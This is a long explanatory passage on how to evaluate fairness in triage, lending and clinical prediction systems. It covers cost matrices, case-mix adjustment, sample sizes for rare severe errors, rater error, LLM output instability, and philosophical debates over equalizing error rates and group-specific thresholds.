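weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty for a disagreement is either the number of levels between the two ratings (linear weighting) or the square of that number (quadratic weighting). Under quadratic weighting, one three-level mistake counts as much as nine one-level mistakes. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool and routine triage* reports agreement under both weightings, and for Thailand it was 0.70 with linear and 0.78 with quadratic. Its reason for preferring quadratic weighting is that rating a red patient, the most urgent, as green is worse than rating the patient as yellow.

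Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, argues that weighted kappa makes triage look more reliable than it is, because it gives too little weight to disagreements of one level. Even those can be dangerous in triage. Weighted kappa in its usual form also ignores direction, so it would stay the same if every wrong rating swapped places with the correct one, turning all undertriage into overtriage. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* penalizes disagreements at the most urgent levels most heavily. This accounts for severity better, but the evaluator has to justify the weights.

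Comparing kappa between groups is riskier still, because the penalty expected by chance depends on the group's mix of patients. For example, two groups of 100 patients might be rated on a three-level scale, with ten mistakes of one level in each group. In one group, half the patients belong at the top level and half at the bottom, and five from each end are rated in the middle. Quadratic kappa is 0.95. In the other, 90 patients belong in the middle and five at each end, and five middle patients are rated too high and five too low. Kappa is 0.67. A sample that includes only some of the levels can also inflate kappa. The multi-national study found perfect agreement in Poland, but its Polish sample contained only red and yellow patients.

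An evaluator can avoid these problems by comparing the groups' whole error tables, cell by cell. Grazioso and colleagues call equality on this test off-diagonal equality, because the mistakes lie off the table's diagonal. A three-level scale has six kinds of mistake and a five-level scale has 20. Leaving out the full table can limit later research. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a review of earlier studies, could not identify the levels at which raters disagreed because the studies had not adequately reported their tables. But a table does not give an overall result. If one group has more patients rated one level too low and another has more rated three levels too low, someone has to decide which is worse. Many of the 20 cells in a five-level comparison will also contain only a handful of people.

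Finally, once an evaluator has calculated each group's loss, they can report the gap between the groups or the loss of the worst-off group. The gap between groups A and B would vanish if the system made enough extra mistakes about group A to raise its loss to 0.23. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The loss of the worst-off group, a measure inspired by John Rawls, avoids this objection because harming group A doesn't lower group B's loss. But that measure would be 0.23 whether group A's loss was 0.01 or 0.22, so it doesn't measure how unequal the groups are.

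### How costs lead to familiar fairness criteria

Several standard fairness criteria compare groups' losses under particular costs. Valdrighi and colleagues show this for loans, using a framework from *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026). They calculate each group's loss with the formula above, but use the costs to the applicant. If every refusal costs the applicant 1 and every approval costs nothing, a group's loss is its refusal rate. Equal losses then mean that the bank approves the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity.

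If only wrongful refusals count as losses, equal losses come close to equality of opportunity, which here means equal refusal rates among creditworthy applicants. The two are not identical when base rates differ. Suppose 80% of one group would repay and the bank refuses 10% of them, while 40% of another group would repay and the bank refuses 20% of them. Wrongful refusals affect 8% of each group, so the losses are equal, but a creditworthy applicant in the second group is twice as likely to be refused. Severe-error rates can also be equal despite this disparity, because they too are calculated over everyone in the group.

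Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, recover the exact criterion by comparing only applicants who would repay. This makes the criterion's moral assumptions easier to see, including that what happens to people who default doesn't matter.

Their main example is an invented cancer drug that cures everyone but gives some patients bad side effects. They measure harm in lost years of healthy life: 0.4 for going untreated, 0.8 for side effects and nothing for a clean cure. The drug is therefore worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is at least 50%, and the hospital already treats everyone above that level. Minority patients are more prone to side effects, so fewer of them get the drug. To satisfy demographic parity, the hospital would have to treat some minority patients below the 50% level, which would harm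 the group it meant to help. A patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects, for example, would expect to lose 0.48 years with the drug and 0.4 without it.

Gupta and colleagues found that the method of comparing losses can matter as much as the costs. They tested lending rules on a set of German credit records, allowing a different rule for each group. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum benefit when fairness meant doing the best for the worst-off group, but less than 75% when it meant completely closing the gap between groups. A bank that saw only the second figure might reject fair lending rules as too expensive.

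### When groups bring different cases

Groups often differ in how hard their cases are. Suppose a triage tool has a loss of 0.05 for patients with clear symptoms and 0.30 for patients with vague ones, whichever group they belong to. If 20% of one group and 60% of another have vague symptoms, the groups' average losses are 0.10 and 0.20, and the whole gap comes from the difference in their mix of cases.

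Case mix can also hide a gap:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, clear symptoms | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Loss, vague symptoms | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Share with vague symptoms | 50% | 25% |
| Overall loss | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The tool does worse for group D on both kinds of patient, but group D has fewer hard cases. To correct for this, the evaluator can calculate what group C's loss would be with group D's mix of patients. That loss is 0.1125, so the adjusted gap is about 0.06 instead of zero.

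Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied such adjustments in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. A disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for each group. They show that even the best possible model, trained on accurate and representative data, will generally perform unequally when the groups differ, so equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness.

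Their remedy is to reweight the whole population to resemble one group in some respect, such as its symptoms, and then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. They tried this on US census survey data with models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when predicting income than when predicting insurance.

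Adjustment can also make a bad system look fair. If the tool handles vague symptoms poorly because its developers collected few examples of them, adjusting for symptoms makes the gap disappear even though group members still suffer more mistakes. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from cases that are hard for any model. Grazioso and colleagues add that adjusting for something closely tied to group membership, such as neighbourhood, may mask a disparity. And if the records leave out some kinds of people, both the raw and the adjusted comparisons may be wrong. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting the two together and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose what to adjust for.

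How much of a gap in error should be excused because the groups' cases differ is partly a moral question. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, imagine one group of defendants who each have a 51% chance of reoffending and another who each have a 49% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the false positive rate is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. Under full adjustment for risk, this gap would count as justified, although the two groups have almost the same risk.

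Menghani and colleagues would instead allow a gap in false positive rates only up to a fixed multiple of the gap in risk. The multiple is the weight given to a false alarm plus the weight given to a miss, divided by the weight given to unequal error rates. If all three weights are equal, the multiple is 2, and a two-point difference in risk would justify a gap of up to four points instead of 100. An evaluator has to choose one more weight to use this rule, but the rule limits how large a gap case mix can justify.

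### Systems that pass on one measure and fail on another

Grazioso and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it. A developer could therefore choose a measure that makes its system look fairer, and recent studies show how much difference that choice could make.

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making a model fairer when it predicts which intensive-care patients will die. One method, reweighting, gives some records more influence in training than others. The reweighted model had high accuracy and almost no false alarms in any group, but it identified only about 15% to 45% of the patients who died, depending on their ethnicity, compared with about 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods.

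A cost matrix makes the choice clearer. Of the 4,400 patients in the test, 494 died. Suppose the reweighted model caught 30% of those deaths with no false alarms, and another model caught 80% but wrongly flagged a quarter of the survivors. These figures are rough midpoints of the study's results. The reweighted model would make 346 mistakes and the other about 1,075. But the reweighted model would have the lower loss only if a miss were less than about four times as bad as a false alarm. Few doctors would accept that ratio if a flag only prompted a closer look at the patient.

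Group size also affected the result. After Al Noman and colleagues adjusted a model by a different method, it caught 80.5% of deaths among Black patients. Among Black women, it caught 94% of deaths for those on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and 40% for those in the "other" insurance category. The 40% is based on only five deaths, so it could easily be chance. Larger subgroups still differed, but by less. Among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", false positive rates ranged from 21% to 37%.

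*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) uses simulated data to show that reweighting can move errors onto the smaller group, especially when the predicted condition is more common in that group. Overall accuracy did not reveal the change, so reweighting could seem to improve fairness without any downside.

A system can also score well on fairness by giving nearly everyone the same useless answer. Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025), in *mFARM*, tested language models on emergency triage and on whether to prescribe opioid painkillers, varying each patient's race and gender. Gemini scored well this way by putting nearly every triage patient at level 1. The researchers warn that the usual fairness tests can reward such models.

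Their own scoring system combines five measures of how a model's predictions shift between groups, and a further score adds accuracy. Including accuracy catches useless models, but none of the five measures reflects how clinically harmful a wrong answer is. A severity-weighted loss would also catch useless models if its matrix penalizes needless emergency care and the evaluator reports each group's loss as well as the gap between groups.

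Even a falling loss can mislead if the system changes the people it judges. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 loan applicants using US credit scores, in an extreme version where a default lowered a person's score and nothing raised it. As the lending rule gave more weight to fairness, the lender approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than repay, and their scores fell. A lender that counted wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals would then have recorded an improvement, because refusing those people the next time would be correct, while one that counted only gains and losses on the loans it made would not. In such cases, an evaluator needs to track what happens to applicants as well as the system's mistakes.

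### A results table to copy

A useful model for reporting comes from a company's audit of software for prior authorization, in which health insurers approve treatment in advance. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) lists each group's error rate, the difference between groups, a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences that fits the data reasonably well) and whether that range stays within a limit of five percentage points. The error rates were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, a difference of 0.5 percentage points, which is well within the limit.

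A five-point limit would be far too generous for severe mistakes. Groups A and B, with severe-error rates of 0.5% and 2%, would pass easily. An evaluator should set a separate, tighter limit for severe mistakes before seeing the results.

The example below gives the loss at three weights for groups A and B after the 600 extra mild mistakes. The adjusted row assumes that group A's loss would be 0.13 if it had group B's mix of cases, and its interval is also invented. If mistakes can be either false alarms or misses, the evaluator should list the two separately within each severity class.

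| | Group A | Group B | Difference (B − A) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 | | |
| Mild mistakes | 450 | 900 | | |
| Severe mistakes | 50 | 200 | | |
| Error rate | 5% | 11% | 6 points | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| Severe-error rate | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5 points | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Mean severity per error (severe = 10) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Loss, severe = 5 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
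| Loss, severe = 10 | 0.095 | 0.29 | 0.195 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| – from mild mistakes | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| – from severe mistakes | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Loss, severe = 20 | 0.145 | 0.49 | 0.345 | 0.28 to 0.41 |
| Loss adjusted for case mix, severe = 10 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.20 |

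## Telling a real gap from chance when severe mistakes are rare

The intervals for groups A and B were narrow because the two groups had 250 severe mistakes between them. Most evaluators observe far fewer, and the precision of a comparison depends mainly on that number. Because the most severe mistakes are usually the rarest, their rates are usually the hardest to compare between groups.

Suppose a hospital checks 300 of a triage tool's ratings and finds no severe mistakes. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result fits any true rate from zero to about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the true rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes the same point to surgeons who report a series of operations without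 a death.

The rule is less helpful for comparing groups because it applies only when the count is zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people may then mix methods. For example, one group might have no severe mistakes in 300 cases and another might have one in 300. An evaluator who used the rule for the first group and the observed share for the second would report 1% and 0.33%, which would make the group with the mistake look safer.

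Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning a comparison. With equal groups and the usual conventions, it becomes:

people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates in the two groups. The 7.85 reflects a 5% significance level (a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size). Distinguishing rates of 20% and 40% takes about 80 people per group. Distinguishing 0.2% and 0.4% takes about 11,700 per group, with only about 23 severe mistakes expected in one group and 47 in the other.

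A large majority group can't make up for a small minority group. If the group with the 0.4% rate has fewer than about 7,800 people, no number of people in the other group will give 80% power. False negative rates are even harder to compare, because only people with the condition count. If 5% of patients have it, finding 11,700 of them takes 234,000 patients.

### Getting more from the same number of cases

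**Oversampling.** An evaluator can check more of the cases where severe mistakes are likely, then weight the results to match the real mix of cases. Suppose 10% of a group's cases look risky, perhaps because the patient's symptoms are vague. The severe-error rate is 3.1% in these cases and 0.1% in the rest, or 0.4% overall. The evaluator can check 2,000 cases.

| Cases checked | Severe mistakes expected | As precise as a random sample of |
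|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 8 | 2,000 |
| 750 risky, 1,250 other | 24 or 25 | 3,800 |
| 1,500 risky, 500 other | 47 | 2,200 |

The last design finds the largest number of severe mistakes, but its estimate is barely more precise than one from random sampling. Its 500 ordinary cases represent 90% of the group, so a single severe mistake among them raises the estimated rate by 0.18 percentage points, almost half of the true rate. If the evaluator forgot to weight the results, the estimate would be 2.4%, about six times the true rate.

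Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses this approach every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that items with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, but every item has some chance of selection, and the score never decides whether an item broke a rule. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which concerns models that almost never fail, also mixes ordinary cases into the sample so that no single case can get an enormous weight.

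The gains from oversampling vary. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a method that combines oversampling with sorting similar cases into batches. For a model that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, checking 100 cases this way was about nine times as efficient as checking 100 at random. On a small set of breast cancer data, oversampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the score was a poor guide to where the mistakes were. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that weighting can't recover kinds of failure that rarely appear in the enriched sample. If the risk score works poorly for one group, that group's estimate will be less precise and may miss mistakes that nobody anticipated.

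Several hospitals can combine their counts if they use the same severity definitions, but they should compare the groups within each hospital first. If one group mostly goes to a hospital where the tool makes more severe mistakes about everyone, the combined counts will show a gap that no single hospital has. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* handles the same problem by giving each of its 27 medical guidelines its own baseline error rate. As with any adjustment for case mix, the evaluator should report the combined gap too.

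**Using the whole severity scale.** A test that compares every level, from no mistake to a severe one, uses many more cases than a test of severe mistakes alone, but it can miss a gap in severe mistakes. In the original counts, group A had 450 mild mistakes and 50 severe ones, while group B had 300 and 200. A standard rank test (the Wilcoxon test) finds almost no evidence of a difference, because group A's extra mild mistakes offset group B's extra severe ones. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work, is about 0.8. Comparing the severe-error rates directly shows the gap clearly. A whole-scale test is a useful addition when the groups differ in the same direction at every level, but it shouldn't replace the comparison of severe-error rates.

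The textbook margin of error fails when counts are tiny. For no severe mistakes in 300 cases, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. An exact interval, calculated from the probability of each possible count, runs from 0% to 1.2%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the rule of three's because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%.

A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, a statement of which rates were plausible before seeing the data. The prior matters a great deal when there are no events. For the same 300 cases with no events, two common priors that are meant to be neutral give upper limits of 1.0% and 0.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using real information instead, such as the record of an earlier version of the system. An evaluator comparing groups should normally use the same prior for each, because different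 priors could create a gap by themselves.

**Partial pooling** pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls small groups hardest. Suppose the overall severe-error rate is 1% and the method gives that average the weight of 500 cases. A group with 2 severe mistakes in 50 cases has a raw rate of 4% and an adjusted rate of 1.3%. A group with 200 in 5,000 has the same raw rate but an adjusted rate of 3.7%. For overlapping groups, such as older Black women, the method can first estimate a rate from the patterns for age, race and sex, then adjust it as far as the group's own data justify.

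Partial pooling prevents false alarms about tiny groups, but it can also hide a small group that the system does treat badly, so the raw counts should appear beside the adjusted rates. Some groups are too small for any test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results would have to be to count as evidence. If a system refuses 40% of all applicants, for example, a group of three can never provide convincing evidence at the 5% level, because even three refusals would happen by chance 6.4% of the time.

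### When raters get the severity wrong

Severity ratings also contain errors, as the modest agreement between clinicians rating transcripts showed. These rating errors matter most when severe mistakes are rare. Suppose the true severe-error rates are 0.2% in one group of 10,000 and 0.4% in another. Raters recognise 90% of the severe mistakes but also wrongly mark 0.5% of all other cases as severe.

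| | Group with 0.2% | Group with 0.4% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True severe mistakes | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Marked severe by one rater | 68 | 86 | 1.3 |
| Marked severe by two raters, independent mistakes | 16 | 33 | 2.0 |
| Marked severe by two raters, some shared mistakes | 26 | 42 | 1.6 |

The false severe ratings, about 50 in each group, outnumber the correct ones and hide most of the gap. Having a second rater review only the 154 cases marked severe removes nearly all the false ratings, provided that rater doesn't know the first rating or the patient's group. But requiring both raters to agree means missing about a fifth of the real severe mistakes. The last row assumes that the second rater repeats one in five of the false ratings, which might happen if some cases confuse everyone. To keep the second rater from guessing the first rating, the evaluator can mix in cases that the first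 rater called mild. This also shows how many severe mistakes the first rater missed.

Dobi and colleagues face the same problem with a language model as the rater. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. They check it against majority votes of three people and, where necessary, correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (share of real cases recognised − false positive rate)

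The correction requires good estimates of the raters' error rates, and comparing groups requires a separate estimate for each group. If raters wrongly marked 0.3% of one group's cases and 0.7% of the other's as severe mistakes, they would create a gap of 0.4 percentage points where none existed.

### When a model disagrees with itself

Some answers in a counterfactual test change at random, as the triage audits showed. The noise floor is how often the answer changes when the case stays the same.

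In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases ten times each through an AI agent that made six decisions about every patient. Two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the agent had no written criteria. Across six models, the overall disagreement rate, or floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted it, so one model's floor is a poor guide to another's. Young and Matthews measured a floor of only 0.4% for Gemini.

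Staying near the floor doesn't prove that a model is fair. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected share of changed answers = average floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends intensive care for a borderline patient 50% of the time if the patient is a man and 60% if she is a woman. Running the same prompt twice gives different answers 49% of the time on average, and swapping the patient's gender gives different answers 50% of the time, so the ten-point gap raises the rate of changed answers by only one point. The gap is much easier to detect by counting the changes in each direction. In 1,000 such pairs, only the woman would get intensive care in about 300 and only the man in about 200, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

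Setting a model's "temperature" to zero turns off the deliberate randomness in its answers. At that setting, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave the same answer each time a prompt was repeated, but a model they reached over the internet still gave a different answer 2.3% of the time. An audit should use the settings the hospital will use, because a model can behave differently without the randomness. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses harmless rewording as another baseline, since a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still react to any change in the text.

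Some effects are far larger than chance variation. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), influences added to the prompt shifted models' choices in triage dilemmas by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points between identical runs.

Running each case many times shows how a model handles those cases, but it doesn't replace testing more cases. An evaluator who treats ten runs of 300 cases as 3,000 independent cases will get confidence intervals that are too narrow.

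### Testing many groups and many kinds of mistake

An evaluator who compares ten groups on four kinds of mistake runs 40 tests. If no gap existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 87%. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but it makes real gaps harder to find. The sample needed to detect a gap between rates of 0.2% and 0.4% would rise from 11,700 to about 24,800 per group.

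In a November 2026 audit, the number of significant differences depended on how the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models, some at several settings, descriptions of patients in pain. They varied only the patient's race and sex, sometimes stating them and sometimes implying them with a name. Of 1,386 comparisons with a white man, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a narrower correction within each model and type of question. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the white man's or offered the Black patient opioids more often.

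Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing one or two main comparisons before they see the data, such as the severe-error rates for women and men, and treating all others as exploratory. An exploratory result in a small group that has not been corrected for multiple comparisons is then a reason to collect more cases rather than to announce a gap or dismiss it.

### Deciding in advance what gap would matter

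"No significant difference" often means only that the sample was small. With only six cases in the pain audit's first study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids. In the larger study, with 50 more cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results remained less certain. Young and Matthews detected no difference in them but say this does not prove there is none.

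To show that a gap is small, an evaluator has to say beforehand how large a gap would matter. This threshold is easier to discuss as a number of severe mistakes than as a percentage. If a group makes 20,000 visits a year to a hospital, a gap of 0.2 percentage points means 40 extra severe mistakes a year, and staff and patients can say whether they would accept that. Singh and colleagues suggest starting instead from the gap that already exists without the AI system. Comparing the two gaps shows whether the system widens the gap, although the existing one may already be unacceptable.

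Anterior's audit of insurance software treats groups as equivalent for practical purposes if the whole 95% interval for the difference between them lies within a limit of five percentage points. If the interval lies entirely outside the limit, there is a meaningful gap. Any other result is inconclusive. The comparison by race had only 920 cases, and its unadjusted interval, from −4.8 to 3.7 percentage points, was just within the limit. But the study had only a 51% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and the interval crossed the limit after adjustment, so the company reported the result as inconclusive.

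This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever says the system is fair, and meeting it for severe mistakes takes a lot of data. If both groups had a true rate of severe mistakes of 0.2%, a study would need about 10,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

When the data can't show whether a gap is real, the report should give the counts, the confidence interval, the smallest gap that would matter and the number of cases needed to detect it. For example, if the system makes one severe mistake among 200 people in one group and four among 200 in another, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.37. The second group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 percentage point lower than the first group's to 4.6 points higher. If a gap of one point would matter, the hospital should report the result as inconclusive and keep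 counting severe mistakes in both groups for as long as it uses the system.

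## Setting thresholds and sending cases to human review

An institution can use a cost matrix to make decisions as well as to audit them. For each person, it chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost, meaning the average cost over many people with the same predicted risks.

Suppose a clinic is deciding whether to test a patient whose risk of having a disease is *p*. Testing is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Not testing is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. Testing is therefore the better choice when:

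*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3%.

As before, the costs include only the extra harm of a wrong decision. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), a standard reference for this kind of decision, also covers when a cost matrix is reasonable. It rules out tables where a mistake costs less than the right answer. Ordinary software can then find the cut-off. An example from scikit-learn, a popular programming library, treats approving a bad credit risk as five times as costly as rejecting a good one, then searches past data for the cut-off with the lowest total cost. The formula would set the cut-off at a 17% risk of being a bad borrower.

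### Three levels instead of two

The same rule works when there are more than two possible decisions. Suppose a triage model gives a patient a 10% chance of being urgent, a 30% chance of being moderate and a 60% chance of being low priority. The hospital uses these costs:

| True level | Rated urgent | Rated moderate | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 4 |
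| Low | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The expected cost of each rating is:

- Urgent: 0.30 × 1 + 0.60 × 2 = 1.5
- Moderate: 0.10 × 5 + 0.60 × 1 = 1.1
- Low: 0.10 × 20 + 0.30 × 4 = 3.2

"Moderate" is the best rating, although the patient is twice as likely to be low priority. Software that picked the most likely level would choose the worst of the three ratings.

### When a model understates one group's risk

The rule depends on the probabilities being right. Suppose that in one group, patients with these predictions really have a 20% chance of being urgent, a 30% chance of being moderate and a 50% chance of being low priority. The expected costs are then 1.3 for "urgent", 1.5 for "moderate" and 5.2 for "low", so the hospital should rate these patients urgent, but it relies on the model's predictions and rates them moderate.

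Among 1,000 such patients, 200 urgent cases would wait too long. In a group with the same scores and cost matrix but accurate predictions, the number would be 100. If the hospital had known the first group's true risks, it would have rated everyone in that group urgent. No urgent patient would have been left waiting, but 800 patients would have been overtriaged.

A wrong probability does damage only if it changes the decision. In this example, with the chance of "moderate" fixed at 30%, "urgent" becomes the best rating once its probability passes about 17%. If the model put that probability at 3% when it was really 5%, the rating would stay the same. More generally, Flores and colleagues argue that a model can support the best decisions if it is calibrated around the threshold, even if it is wrong elsewhere.

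Ranking people well by risk isn't enough if the score is miscalibrated. In a public set of intensive-care records, a standard score for predicting death ranked African American patients by risk better than it ranked white patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for African American patients and hardly miscalibrated for white patients. The sample was too small to say whether this holds more widely.

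Using a model in a new place can cause the same problem. Suppose developers build a model where 5% of patients have a disease, and a hospital uses it where 10% do. If the disease looks the same in both places, a patient with a score of 2% really has a risk of about 4%, which is above the 3% threshold. The model would miss more cases in a group that mostly attends that hospital.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using survey data on 18,000 US adults. Earlier research suggested that screening for diabetes usually benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%, which implies that a missed case is about 66 times as bad as a needless test. A model that used age and body mass index but not race estimated a risk of 1.15% for some Asian patients, about 2% of whom had diabetes, and 1.9% for some white patients, 1.3% of whom had it. With this model,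 nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test that was likely to benefit them, while about 9% of white patients would have one that was unlikely to benefit them.

Adding race to the model corrected this. But when the researchers trained a model on doctors' diagnoses, without the survey's blood tests, it understated everyone's risk. It understated risk most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it included race. People who see a doctor less often are less likely to have a diagnosis on record. A hospital that checked the model's calibration against those same diagnoses would not detect the error.

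### Should groups have different thresholds?

Even with accurate risk estimates, a single threshold usually produces different error rates for groups with different base rates, as it did with COMPAS. An institution can equalise false positive or false negative rates by giving each group its own threshold. The argument for doing so is that two defendants who would both stay out of trouble seem entitled to the same chance of avoiding jail, whatever their race.

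The philosopher Robert Long (2020) rejects this in a paper subtitled *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*. He imagines a teacher grading two classes of 30 students. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, the numbers are reversed. The teacher is equally reliable in both, in that 20% of the Bs she gives should have been As. She gives 10 Bs in the first class, two of them wrong, and 20 in the second, four of them wrong. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A (10%) get a B in the first class, compared with 4 of 10 (40%) in the second.

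A student in the second class who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long argues that the student has no reason to wish he had been in the first class, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way. Long concludes that the higher rate isn't unfair in itself if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group. Equalising the rates would mean raising grades in one class or lowering them in the other for reasons unrelated to the papers.

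Long adds a case where equalizing false positive rates would hurt the group it is supposed to protect. If a city gave cash to people at high risk of arrest, equal rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

The grading example is convincing because the student could take his paper with him to the other class, but a defendant's record might have been different had he belonged to the other group. If police watch his neighbourhood more closely than others, he might have grown up elsewhere, behaved the same way and been arrested less often, so he does have a reason to wish he belonged to that group. Long accepts much of this. He thinks COMPAS is probably miscalibrated as a measure of crime, as opposed to arrests, and that courts should correct for it. He also accepts that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of such problems, and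 that needless detentions may do more harm per person when concentrated in one community.

Long thinks different thresholds are justified when mistakes harm one group more. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If jail does twice as much harm to members of one group, for example because they are more likely to lose their jobs or homes, their threshold should be 67%. This calculation does not depend on the difference in base rates.

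Long also holds that when a given mistake is equally harmful to everyone, a fair procedure has to be calibrated. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, disputes the idea that fairness is only about calibration. He argues that people don't think a lack of calibration is unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

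Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object to equalizing error rates because doing so can leave some members of each group worse off. With the 1.5% threshold and a model that includes race, the false negative rate for diabetes screening was 1.7% for white patients and less than 0.1% for Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%. But white patients with a risk of 1% would then have tests that weren't worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with a risk of 2% would go without tests they needed.

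One reply is that fairness may be a matter of principle as well as results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reasonably accept some worse screening to keep race out of medicine entirely, because using it may encourage beliefs about inherent differences between races. They ask only that people state this tradeoff.

The diabetes example also differs from many decisions because the test is meant to help the person who takes it. When a court jails a defendant to protect other people, a higher threshold for one group helps defendants in that group but puts possible victims at risk. The claim that equal error rates harm members of every group doesn't directly apply to such decisions, and we again have to decide whose harm counts.

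Scarce resources can also force a choice between helping the most people and dividing help evenly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, where Black residents lived further from the courthouse and so cost more to transport. The most efficient plan increased court appearances by 730 but gave Black residents only about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides increased appearances by 710. The researchers gave 144 Americans a similar choice, and only 19% preferred the most efficient plan.

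### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods often close a gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no benefit to anyone else. They imagine software that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A developer can reduce the gap by moving some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from "low risk" to "high risk", which leads to more needless scans but fewer missed cancers. At some point, moving more Black patients would reduce accuracy too much. The developer can still close the rest of the gap by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but the software will then miss more cancers in white patients.

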